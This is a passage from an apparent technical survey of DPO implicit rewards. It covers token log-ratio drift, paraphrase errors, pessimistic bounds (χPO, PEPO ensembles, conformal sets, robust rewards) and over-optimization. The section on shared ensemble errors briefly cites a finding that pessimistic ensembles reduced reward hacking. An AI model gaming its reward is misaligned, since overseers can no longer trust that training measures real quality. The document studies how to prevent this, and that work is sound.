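They also measured how much each log-ratio varied over the second half of training. The variance was larger where the reference model was more uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86), though this relationship was weaker for tokens with large log-ratios. Arithmetic explains part of the relationship. If training raises one token's logit by a small amount δ and leaves the others unchanged, the token's log-probability rises by about (1 − p)δ. That is 0.01δ for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.8δ for one with probability 0.2. Log-ratios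 at uncertain positions therefore change more even when the preference there is no harder to learn.

Zhao and colleagues use this variance to estimate the noise in a log-ratio, but it measures drift during one run, not sampling error. In the earlier example where people compared only aa and bb, gradient descent moved the log-ratio of the first a smoothly from 0 to 0.356, so it varies across checkpoints even though there is no noise. Once training converges, the log-ratio stops changing, although other policies fit the same comparison equally well. All checkpoints in a run share the same data and seed, so their spread doesn't measure how much the log-ratio would change with different data.

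Credit can also move along the response during training. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a variant of DPO that scores each prefix. Early in training, the difference between preferred and rejected responses was concentrated in the middle and later parts, then it shifted towards earlier prefixes and finally became concentrated near the end of the response. The paper interprets this as credit narrowing to the prefixes that matter most. Even if that is right, a developer who picks a checkpoint after looking at the token values can choose where the credit appears to fall, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

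### Why log-ratios fall for good answers

Some of the drift is predictable. The KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model is the average of log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's own choices. The log-ratio has the opposite sign and a factor of β, so

E_ref[ β log( π/π_ref ) ] = −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The training penalty uses the other direction of the divergence, averaged over the trained model's choices. Both directions are zero when the models are identical and positive otherwise, so the average log-ratio over the reference model's responses becomes negative as soon as training changes the model.

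A negative log-ratio doesn't mean that a response is worse than the reference model's average. In the earlier example with four two-token responses, the log-ratios under the optimal policy were 0.760, −1.240, −0.240 and −0.240. The reference model wrote each response equally often, so the average log-ratio is −0.240. The responses ba and bb have negative log-ratios even though both have a reward of 1, which equals the reference model's average reward.

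Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to explain why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio should fall below zero. In the Reddit summary experiments with such a reference model, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the gap between them widened. Without the fine-tuning, the log-ratios showed little trend, and those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

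The identity concerns an average over the reference model's responses, so it doesn't determine how far a particular preferred response should fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including pairs of very similar responses, limited model capacity and the "squeezing effect". *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) recounts Ren and Sutherland's finding that lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on whichever token is already most likely.

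For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third appears in a rejected response. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the third token's log-probability changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The new probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second token's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.26 although nobody judged that token, and its log-ratio at β = 1 is −0.13.

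These falls in likelihood tend to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, under DPO, 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21 per cent under the paper's alternative loss. The persistence under DPO looks like systematic movement rather than random variation around a settled value.

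The gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses can also grow larger than people's choices would justify. *ACPO* (2026) trained a model on images and text with standard DPO. The implicit reward of the preferred responses rose briefly, then fell to about +2, while the implicit reward of the rejected responses fell to −25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 27 means people would choose the rejected response about once in 500 billion comparisons. Such gaps can arise because many datasets contain only one judgment per pair, and the DPO loss on a pair always falls as its gap grows. The size of the log-ratios then depends partly on when training stops.

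Whether falling probabilities do harm depends on where the probability goes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites an earlier paper by Razin and others, which found the fall catastrophic only when the probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning. For comparisons between tokens, subtracting the average log-ratio under the reference model in the same state removes the general fall. This leaves the token's soft Q-value minus the average soft Q-value under the reference model. In the two-token example, the first token's log-ratios of 0.194 and −0.240 become 0.217 and −0.217. The subtraction corrects the level within a state but not any error in the differences between tokens.

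### Seeds and samples of comparisons

No published study appears to have retrained a DPO model with several seeds, or on resampled comparisons, and reported how much individual token log-ratios changed. Researchers more often repeat runs to put error bars on test scores. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, trained with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Such scores are weak evidence of how a model divides credit among tokens.

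Work on explicit reward models suggests that token log-ratios may differ somewhat between models trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same data and found that they gave different rewards to identical responses, which it attributes to limited data and randomness in training. But those rewards came from a separate output layer, and each applied to a whole response.

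*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) provides the closest measurement for log-ratios. It trained a group of policies that shared most of their weights, and randomly reweighted the data for each policy. On three molecular design tasks, the variance of the implicit rewards across policies correlated at 0.47 to 0.50 with the squared error. Under the paper's assumptions, even perfectly calibrated variances could reach a correlation of at most 0.577, because a single squared error is a noisy measure of expected error.

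The policies therefore tended to disagree more where the errors were larger. But the correlation doesn't show that the disagreement was large enough to give reliable lower bounds. If every variance were a hundred times smaller, the correlation would be the same, but the lower bounds would be far too high. The rewards also applied to whole molecules, so the result doesn't extend directly to single tokens.

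In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) came close to testing sampling error. They divided the prompts into five parts and trained five models, leaving out a different part each time. But they scored each comparison only with the model that had not trained on its prompt, so there is one log-ratio per response and no way to calculate the spread across models.

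A similar design could measure the spread if all five models scored the same new text. For a token with log-ratios d₁ to d₅ and mean d̄, the standard error would be approximately

√( (4/5) · Σ (dⱼ − d̄)² )

This is the jackknife, a standard way of estimating sampling error by leaving out part of the data. If the five log-ratios are 0.30, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.42, the standard error is 0.08. Their ordinary standard deviation, 0.045, understates the error because any two models share three-quarters of their training data. Five runs would give only a rough estimate, and differences between seeds would inflate it, but the experiment would still measure the relevant quantity.

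A confidence bound covers new comparisons from the same population of annotators, but not a switch to more careless ones. Khorasani and colleagues point out that choices determine a reward difference only relative to how noisy people's judgments are. If the true difference is 2 and the judgments are twice as noisy as the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes, people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time. DPO would then estimate a difference of 1, however much data it had.

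### Reference models and β

For a fixed reward, a token's value depends on β. The optimal log-ratio of "68" in the multiplication example is 0.18 at β = 1 and 0.031 at β = 0.1. The ranking of tokens at different positions can also change with β, as the table shows for two tokens that raise the reference model's chance of success.

| Effect on the chance of success | Log-ratio at β = 1 | Log-ratio at β = 0.1 |
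|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| From 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.170 | 0.034 |

The second token gets ten times as much credit as the first at β = 1 and half as much at β = 0.1, and neither result is an error.

Replacing the reference model has a similar effect. Suppose a better reference model writes "68" with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7, and everything after that token stays the same. Its chance of success before the token rises from 0.66 to 0.86. At β = 0.1, the optimal log-ratio of "68" falls from 0.031 to 0.0045, because the better model would probably have written "68" anyway, so writing it raises the chance of success by less.

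When the reference model isn't available, the reference probability is set to 1, according to *Reward Auditor* (2025), so the score depends only on the trained model's probability. This can reverse the order of tokens, because rare tokens get low scores even when training has made them more likely. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and leaves another's at 0.99. At β = 1, the first token has the higher log-ratio (0.69 versus 0) but the lower log-probability (−3.91 versus −0.01).

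These calculations are for exact optimal policies. No published study appears to have measured how trained models' token log-ratios change when only the reference model or β changes.

Small chances of success make the values especially sensitive. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the exponential-average formula gives a soft value of

V = 0.1 · log( 1 + p(e¹⁰ − 1) )

where p is the reference model's chance of success. If a token reduces p from 0.001 to 0.0001, V falls from 0.31 to 0.12, a log-ratio of about −0.20. A token that reduces p from 0.8 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only −0.07. In terms of average reward the first token costs 0.0009 and the second costs 0.4. At β = 1 the soft value would fall only from 0.0017 to 0.0002 in the rare case.

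Such values are hard to check by sampling, because estimating a probability of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value takes about a million continuations. On very hard problems, a log-ratio can therefore depend heavily on a probability that no one has measured, either from the training data or in a practical test.

### Paraphrases

People would usually give two equivalent phrases similar rewards, so a large gap between the phrases' log-ratios is a sign of error. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree and four rejected responses that disagree. They then trained log-ratio and explicit reward models from each of four small language models.

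Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models again scored 100 per cent, while the log-ratio models scored 2.2 per cent on training prompts and 1.9 per cent on new ones. The log-ratio models therefore nearly always ranked a paraphrased disagreement above a paraphrased agreement, whereas guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

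Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one small training step on a preferred response changes the log-ratio of another response. The change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the network's internal representations of the two contexts by a coefficient. For a token u in the other response and a token v in the preferred one, the coefficient is

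ρ = 1[u = v] − π(u | context of v) − π(v | context of u) + Σ π(w | context of u) π(w | context of v)

Here 1[u = v] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tokens w. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens and tends to be negative for different tokens that could easily replace each other, as in a paraphrase. For a rejected response, the effect has the opposite sign.

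A small example shows how the ranking can reverse. A model gives "absolutely" and "definitely" probability 1/2 each after the opening of an agreeing response, and "never" and "hardly" probability 1/2 each after the opening of a disagreeing one. The preferred response uses "absolutely" and the rejected one uses "never". For "definitely" and "absolutely", ρ is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, so raising "absolutely" lowers "definitely". Likewise, lowering "never" raises "hardly".

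If training moves "absolutely" to 0.8 and "never" to 0.2, the log-ratio at β = 1 is −0.92 for "definitely" and +0.47 for "hardly". The model has learned the comparison between "absolutely" and "never", but its log-ratios rank the equivalent words "definitely" and "hardly" in the opposite order. An explicit reward model avoids this if its internal representation of "definitely" is close to that of "absolutely".

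The formula assumes that training leaves the internal representations fixed. Under that assumption, and with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio model does no better than chance on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training. The weakness remained in experiments where they trained the whole network, and also when they removed the reference model from the score.

The results were more mixed on realistic data. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly by models built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

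| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same comparisons, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New comparisons of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

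After training on chat, log-ratios scored ten points higher than the other kind of reward on mathematics and code, so they are not always worse. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. After training on mathematics, the two kinds of reward were about equal on chat and code, but both were close to chance.

*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, points to the same weakness. The log-ratios of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0 per cent. This comparison is less controlled because the models had different training data, so the way of computing the reward may account for only part of the gap.

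In the experiment on agreement, the log-ratio models ranked about 98 per cent of the paraphrased pairs wrongly, and the standard deviation of the accuracy was below 4 percentage points. This consistency is the most worrying result for a pessimistic bound, because a margin based on disagreement between runs would miss the errors.

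## Pessimistic bounds on whole responses

A valid pessimistic bound needs a defined target, a model of how the estimate can go wrong, and a stated probability of holding for every response the optimiser might pick. The spread between runs is not enough on its own.

### Target, error model and probability

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, so a lower bound on a response's reward is meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point. One option is to bound the response's reward minus the average reward of the recorded responses to the same prompt.

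The error model describes how people's choices arise from rewards. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, every judgment is equally noisy. Khorasani and colleagues let the noise vary from prompt to prompt, and point out that a single pair of responses is not enough to estimate it, though most prompts in their data have only one pair. The same lower bound of 1 may then correspond to a larger difference in reward for a vague question than for a clear one.

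A lower bound must still hold with its stated probability after an optimiser has used it to select a response. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate responses has a 95 per cent lower bound. About 50 of the bounds will be too high, and an optimiser that picks the response with the highest bound is more likely to pick one of those. For all 1,000 bounds to hold with 95 per cent probability, each can have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. With normally distributed errors, that raises the margin from 1.64 to 3.89 standard errors.

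Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fully specify a pessimistic bound for an explicit reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that a second weighted sum describes how reliable each annotator is. For large samples, these assumptions give a confidence interval for every reward, and the system picks the candidate with the highest lower limit. Linearity also sets the zero point, because the weights learned from reward differences determine the reward's level too. DPO log-ratios lack this linear structure, so most work on pessimism for DPO changes the policy instead of giving each response an interval.

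### Coverage

How far an optimiser can go wrong depends on how well the data sample the responses it might choose. For a policy π and a prompt x, the usual measure is

C(π) = Σ π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x)

where the sum runs over all responses y, and π_data is the distribution that produced the recorded responses. With several prompts, C(π) is averaged over them. It equals 1 if π matches the data and grows as π favours responses that are rare there. Single-policy coverage is C(π\*) for one comparison policy π\*. All-policy coverage is the largest C(π) over every policy the training could produce.

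In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use a test case with three responses.

| Response | Share of the data | Average reward | C(π) if π always writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 1.0 | 25 |
| B | 0.93 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.03 | 1.0 | 33.3 |

Single-policy coverage is 1.08 for a comparison policy that always writes the best response, B, while all-policy coverage is 33.3. If the estimated rewards have a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data, the average error under π can be as large as 0.1 · √C(π), which is 0.10 for a policy that always writes B and 0.58 for one that always writes C.

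To see why plain DPO depends on the larger number, ignore the KL penalty and let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimated reward. Its estimate is at least as high as that of π\*, so

true(π\*) − true(π̂) ≤ [ true(π\*) − estimate(π\*) ] + [ estimate(π̂) − true(π̂) ]

The second bracket is how much the estimate overstates the chosen policy's value. DPO limits it only through the KL penalty, so the data must cover whatever policy training produces. If every estimate is a lower bound, the second bracket is never positive. Only the error on π\* then remains, so the data need to cover only π\*.

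### Chi-squared preference optimization

The KL penalty only weakly limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. If the rewards span a range of R = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can still multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty, which equals β · C(π) when the data come from the reference model. The penalty therefore grows with the same quantity that bounds how badly reward errors can mislead the policy. With this penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in this example.

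They keep the KL penalty as well, because the chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where no reward can be read off. If z is the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, the two penalties together give

r(x, y) = β ( z + log z ) + a constant for the prompt

Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, puts z + log z where DPO has log z, and clips very large differences.

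Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four responses, two of which, b and c, are so rare that the data may miss them. The table works through their example for 100 comparisons and β = 0.1. There is a 13 per cent chance that neither b nor c appears in the data. In that case, even if the learner is told that one of them is worth 1 and the other 0, it has no evidence about which is which and may choose the wrong one.

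| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO probability | χPO probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| b | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| d | 0.490 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Both methods have the same wrong rewards. The DPO policy earns 0.20 on average, less than the reference model's 0.26, while the χPO policy earns 0.47. Always writing a would earn 0.50. DPO also makes both responses in the data less likely, which is another way the falling likelihoods described earlier can arise. Increasing β to about 0.22 would raise DPO's average to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β works well.

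Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≲ V · exp(2R) · √( C(π\*) log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here J is the average true reward, n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, V caps the differences in implicit reward, and ≲ leaves out constants. The bound depends on coverage only through C(π\*), the coverage of π\*. The suitable β also depends on C(π\*), which nobody knows, and choosing β without knowing it puts C(π\*) outside the square root.

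The theorem also assumes that the reference model wrote the recorded responses. When other models wrote them, χPO measures distance from the wrong distribution. Barla and colleagues tested this on their three responses. They set the reference model's probability of C, a poor response, to 0.9995, while B still made up 93 per cent of the data. χPO failed because it treated B as poorly supported. This mismatch is extreme, but some mismatch is common, since developers often train small models on responses from larger ones.

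χPO's guarantee concerns the policy's average reward, so it does not make the implicit rewards lower bounds. In the table, χPO's implicit reward for c is still 1 higher than for b, although b's true reward is higher. The implicit rewards also don't split neatly among tokens, because they include z, which is a product over tokens, as well as log z, which is a sum.

### Adding a supervised loss

Another way to make a policy cautious is to train it against the least favourable reward function that still explains the comparisons reasonably well. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the problem

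max over π, min over r: η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + loss of r on the comparisons

The inner minimum selects a reward function r that fits the data and also gives π as little reward as possible. If the data contain no comparisons of the responses that are likely under π, r can assign those responses a lower reward without fitting the data any worse. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the baseline policy, written "base", supplies the zero point. The parameter η sets the strength of the pessimism.

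This looks impractical, but if the maximum and minimum can change places, the best π for each r has the exponential form derived earlier. Substituting it leaves the ordinary DPO loss plus

−ηβ · E_base[ log π(y|x) ]

This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on responses from the baseline. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset.

In one example, people preferred *a* to *b* once and nobody judged *c*. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. DPO reaches its lowest possible loss whenever *b* has probability zero, so a policy that writes *a* half the time and *c* half the time fits as well as one that always writes *a*. The added supervised term favours the policy that always writes *a*. Changing β would not have this effect, because β only scales the update from each comparison, while the supervised term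 changes its direction.

Their bound on the loss relative to π\* shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient for π\* and the baseline. The data don't have to cover any other policy. However, exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a convexity condition on the reward functions. Linear models satisfy it, but Huang and colleagues argue that language models do not. They prove that without this condition, the combined loss can fail even when the data cover π\* well. The supervised term may still help a large network, but the theorem can't be used to explain why.

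Barla and colleagues object that choosing a baseline covered by the data requires knowing how the data were sampled. This objection is weaker here than for χPO, because the loss needs only examples from the baseline, and the preferred responses already in the dataset can serve as those examples. The theorem, however, uses exact averages over the baseline.

### The same values used optimistically

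Reversing the sign of the supervised term encourages exploration instead of caution. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study training in which the model writes new responses and receives new judgments in every round. They also interpret DPO as implicitly approximating the optimal soft Q-function. Their method, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model. This favours policies that give high implicit rewards to other responses, and the next round of judgments shows whether those rewards are accurate.

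Without such a term, online DPO can learn very slowly. Xie and colleagues prove this with an example that has only two possible responses, where the reference model rarely writes the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. In a small experiment, XPO matched other online variants of DPO with much less preference data.

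XPO therefore wastes a few judgments on an overestimate before new data correct it. With a fixed dataset, no new data arrive to correct the overestimate before users see the result. Whether to bias the estimates upward or downward depends on whether more feedback is coming, not on the Q-values.

### An ensemble of DPO policies

Barla and colleagues use several DPO policies to measure how uncertain the reward of a particular response is, which neither χPO nor the supervised loss does. Their method, Pessimistic Ensemble-based Preference Optimization (PEPO), doesn't require knowing which models wrote the responses.

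Training divides the comparisons into L disjoint subsets and fits one policy to each. A small change to the DPO loss makes a given share of wins imply a smaller difference in reward. In the theoretical version, this amounts to adding two losses to a response's record. If response a beat response b in six of eight comparisons, its estimated chance of winning falls from 6/8 to 6/10, and the implied difference in reward falls from 1.10 to 0.41. The experiments use a constant adjustment instead, and varying it made little difference.

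PEPO then centres each policy's log-ratios. For a prompt x, let ζ_ℓ be the average of log( π_ℓ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the responses to x recorded in the other subsets. The pessimistic reward is the lowest centred value among the L members:

r⁻(x, y) = β · min over ℓ of [ log( π_ℓ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − ζ_ℓ ]

A response scores well only if every member rates it well relative to the recorded responses. The optimal policy for r⁻ under the KL penalty is proportional to

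f(y) = min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) exp(−ζ_ℓ)

Turning f into probabilities would require summing over every possible response. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by drawing a response from one member, accepting it with a probability that depends on f, and trying again after a rejection. For draws from member j, a correct acceptance probability is f(y) divided by π_j(y|x) exp(−ζ_j), which never exceeds 1. Barla and colleagues divide by π_j(y|x) alone, and that ratio can exceed 1 when ζ_j is negative, as average log-ratios usually are.

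The more the members disagree, the more draws are rejected. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on, and many prompts reached the limit of about 16 attempts. Generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 processor. Replacing the minimum with the members' mean probability minus 0.1 standard deviations cut this to about 4 hours, with 1.2 attempts per answer. The guarantee requires subtracting √(L − 1) standard deviations, so it does not hold for the faster version. The token-level form described in the next section avoids rejection.

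### Why centring matters

Suppose the reference model is uniform over two responses and β = 1. One ensemble member has implicit rewards of 2 and 0 for the responses, and the other has 2 and 1. Taking the lowest reward for each response gives 2 and 0, a gap of 2. However, each member's log-ratios are its rewards minus its own soft value, which is 1.434 for the first member and 1.620 for the second.

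| Quantity | First response | Second response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (2, 0) as log-ratios | 0.566 | −1.434 | 2 |
| Rewards (2, 1) as log-ratios | 0.380 | −0.620 | 1 |
| Minimum of the rewards | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum of uncentred log-ratios | 0.380 | −1.434 | 1.81 |
| Minimum after PEPO's centring, both responses equally common in the data | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

The last three rows have the same members and the same reward differences between responses, and only the zero point differs. Adding a constant to all of one member's rewards leaves its policy unchanged but can change which member supplies each minimum. The gap of 2 also depends on the choice of zero point, since it assumes that both members give the first response the same reward. Setting the second response's reward to zero for both members would give minimum rewards of 1 and 0, and a gap of 1.

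The zero point should depend on the question. If we want a lower bound on how much better the first response is than the second, the second should be the zero point, and the bound is 1. PEPO measures each response against the average recorded response, so every member has the same zero point, defined by actual text. Uncentred log-ratios have no common zero point because each member's are measured against its own soft value. That value depends on the member's rewards for all responses, including those nobody compared, so one absurdly high reward can lower its log-ratios for every other response.

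The example also shows the problem with the acceptance rule. The second member has ζ = −0.120 and generates the first response with probability 0.731, while f is 0.824, so the published ratio is 1.13, which cannot be a probability. With the corrected denominator, the sampler always accepts the first response and accepts the second 61 per cent of the time, which produces the intended probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

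### What Theorem 3.3 covers

Of all these methods, PEPO comes closest to a lower bound on each response. Its target is the response's reward minus the average reward of the recorded distribution, and the stated result is that all such bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. From this, Theorem 3.3 derives a bound on the output policy's shortfall relative to any π\*, measured as reward minus KL penalty:

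shortfall ≤ Õ( √( C(π\*) · exp(R) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ) )

Here |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of responses, R the range of the rewards, and N the number of comparisons. Õ omits logarithmic factors and powers of R. A second bound falls faster as N grows when β is large. Neither bound contains an all-policy coverage term or requires knowing π_data.

The setting is tabular, so each prompt and response has its own entry and nothing learned about one response carries over to another. This makes the bound too large to be useful for text, since |A|² is about 10⁹⁴ even for ten-token responses. The exponential term also means that widening the reward range from 1 to 10 multiplies the comparisons needed by about 8,100. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that an exponential dependence is unavoidable with fixed data.

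The theorem also sets the number of members, L, to 7 log(|X||A|²/δ)/2, rounded up. For one prompt with three responses and δ = 0.05, that is 19 members, whereas the language-model experiments used two to four. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one estimate is low enough, but each member learns from less data. In a test with 20 possible answers, using three members gave the fastest learning.

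One step of the proof also appears to need repair. It applies the two added losses to both responses in a pair. If a has won six of eight comparisons, this requires a's gap over b to be 0.41 and b's gap over a to be −1.39. No single policy can satisfy both, because one gap is always the negative of the other. PEPO takes the minimum for one response and the maximum for the other, which adds some caution and may be enough to make the result hold, but the published argument doesn't establish this.

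The experiments motivate PEPO more clearly than the theorem does. Barla and colleagues trained several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and tested each after every epoch, or pass through the data. On AlpacaEval 2, every model's win rate against its version before DPO rose during the first few epochs and then fell markedly. Stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not solve the problem, because later checkpoints with a higher loss often had better win rates.

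The rise and fall fits over-optimization, but it doesn't establish that poor coverage is the cause. Ordinary overfitting could produce a similar curve, since repeated passes keep widening the gaps on pairs judged only once. Comparing repeated passes over old data with single passes over new pairs of the same kind would help separate the two explanations.

### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction calibrates uncertainty on held-out cases without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preferences. The method trains a first DPO policy on part of the comparisons and uses the rest to measure how often people's choices are unlikely under that policy. These results set a threshold for how unlikely an outcome can be, and for a new pair of responses, the method keeps every outcome within that threshold. The set may contain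 one outcome, such as "a wins", or both.

The method then turns the set of outcomes into a set of reward gaps by keeping every gap under which the observed choice would fall in the outcome set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. α is the accepted risk that the set of gaps misses the true gap, and γ is the smaller accepted risk that the outcome set misses the observed choice. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the required probability is 0.75. The method then keeps only gaps of at least log 3 ≈ 1.10 if the outcome set contains just "a wins", and keeps every gap if it contains both outcomes.

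Finally, the policy trains on unlabeled pairs, against the worst gap in each pair's set. The best implicit gap is 1.10 for a pair whose set contains only "a wins", however confident the first policy was, and zero for a pair whose set contains both outcomes. This prevents the gap from growing without limit, as it can when DPO trains on single judgments.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source in no particular order. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model, or its extension to rankings, is correct. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the risk rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). In the example, a discrepancy of 0.05 doubles the risk from 20 to 40 per cent.

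Even with a correct model, the 20 per cent failure rate is an average over random future pairs. A set that allows every gap cannot fail, so all the failures fall on pairs with informative sets. If only 30 per cent of pairs have informative sets, up to two-thirds of their bounds could be false without violating the guarantee. An optimiser selects for high lower bounds, so it would exploit these pairs. Selection also breaks exchangeability, because a response chosen for its high score is not a random draw.

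The measured gains are small so far. On rankings of six responses with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the average size of the prediction sets by 2.8 per cent compared with DPO. It ranked 66.6 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5 per cent for DPO.

### A robust reward

An ensemble can also supply a distribution of possible rewards for each response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, reduce the distribution to one cautious number:

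r_rob = −β log E[ exp( −r/β ) ]

The average is over the possible rewards r of a single response. The formula comes from a game in which an adversary may shift the distribution towards low rewards but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The result approaches the mean reward as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, but note that the two could differ.

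The pessimistic bound is the soft-value formula with the signs reversed. A policy can steer towards good continuations, but it can't choose which theory of people's preferences is true, so uncertainty about the reward calls for the opposite weighting.

If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues recommend this version for small ensembles, but it can be very inaccurate when β is small. Suppose four members give a response a reward of 2 and a fifth gives it −1. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.43 and the normal version gives 0.50. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84 and the normal version gives −7.6, which is far below the lowest member's reward of −1.

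The probability that the true reward exceeds the formula's result also varies, because the normal version subtracts σ/(2β) standard deviations. At β = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, it subtracts half a standard deviation, and the probability is 69 per cent. At σ = 0.4, it subtracts two standard deviations, and the probability is 98 per cent. These percentages assume that the distribution is calibrated, meaning that true rewards are distributed as it predicts. For DPO policies, the members' log-ratios need centring first, or differences in their soft values will count as uncertainty about the response.

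### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. If four members have independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest estimate is too high only when all four are, which happens one time in 16. Suppose instead that each member's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 0.3 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.1, both normally distributed with mean zero. The lowest estimate is then too high about 37 per cent of the time. Adding members helps little, because they all have the same shared error.

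Hahami and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles of explicit reward models. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members can share failure modes, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are strongly correlated.

PEPO's disjoint subsets make the random errors in the judgments independent, which is an advantage over retraining on the same data. But in the language-model experiments, all members are small adapters, adding about 1 per cent to the parameters of one frozen model, and GPT-4 scored all the responses. If GPT-4 favours long answers, every member learns that preference, and taking the minimum does not remove it. The shared architecture may also lead to shared errors. In the paraphrase experiment by Razin and colleagues, log-ratio models built from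 four different language models nearly all made the same mistake.

Barla and colleagues measured win rates but not how often the lower bounds held. People could test the bounds by comparing responses the optimiser chose with recorded responses to the same prompts. If the lower bound on each reward gap is at least 1, people should prefer the chosen response at least 73 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. A much lower share would show that the bounds are too high, even if all members agree.

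## Pessimistic bounds token by token

Sampling whole responses from PEPO is slow, so Barla and colleagues used a faster version in most of their language-model experiments. It combines the ensemble members at every token instead of once per response, so it also gives a pessimistic estimate of each token's log-ratio.

### The lowest probability any member gives

In a state s, each ensemble member ℓ gives every possible next token a a probability π_ℓ(a|s). The token-level rule takes the lowest of these probabilities for each token and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

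π_out(a|s) = min over ℓ of π_ℓ(a|s) / Σ [ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(b|s) ]

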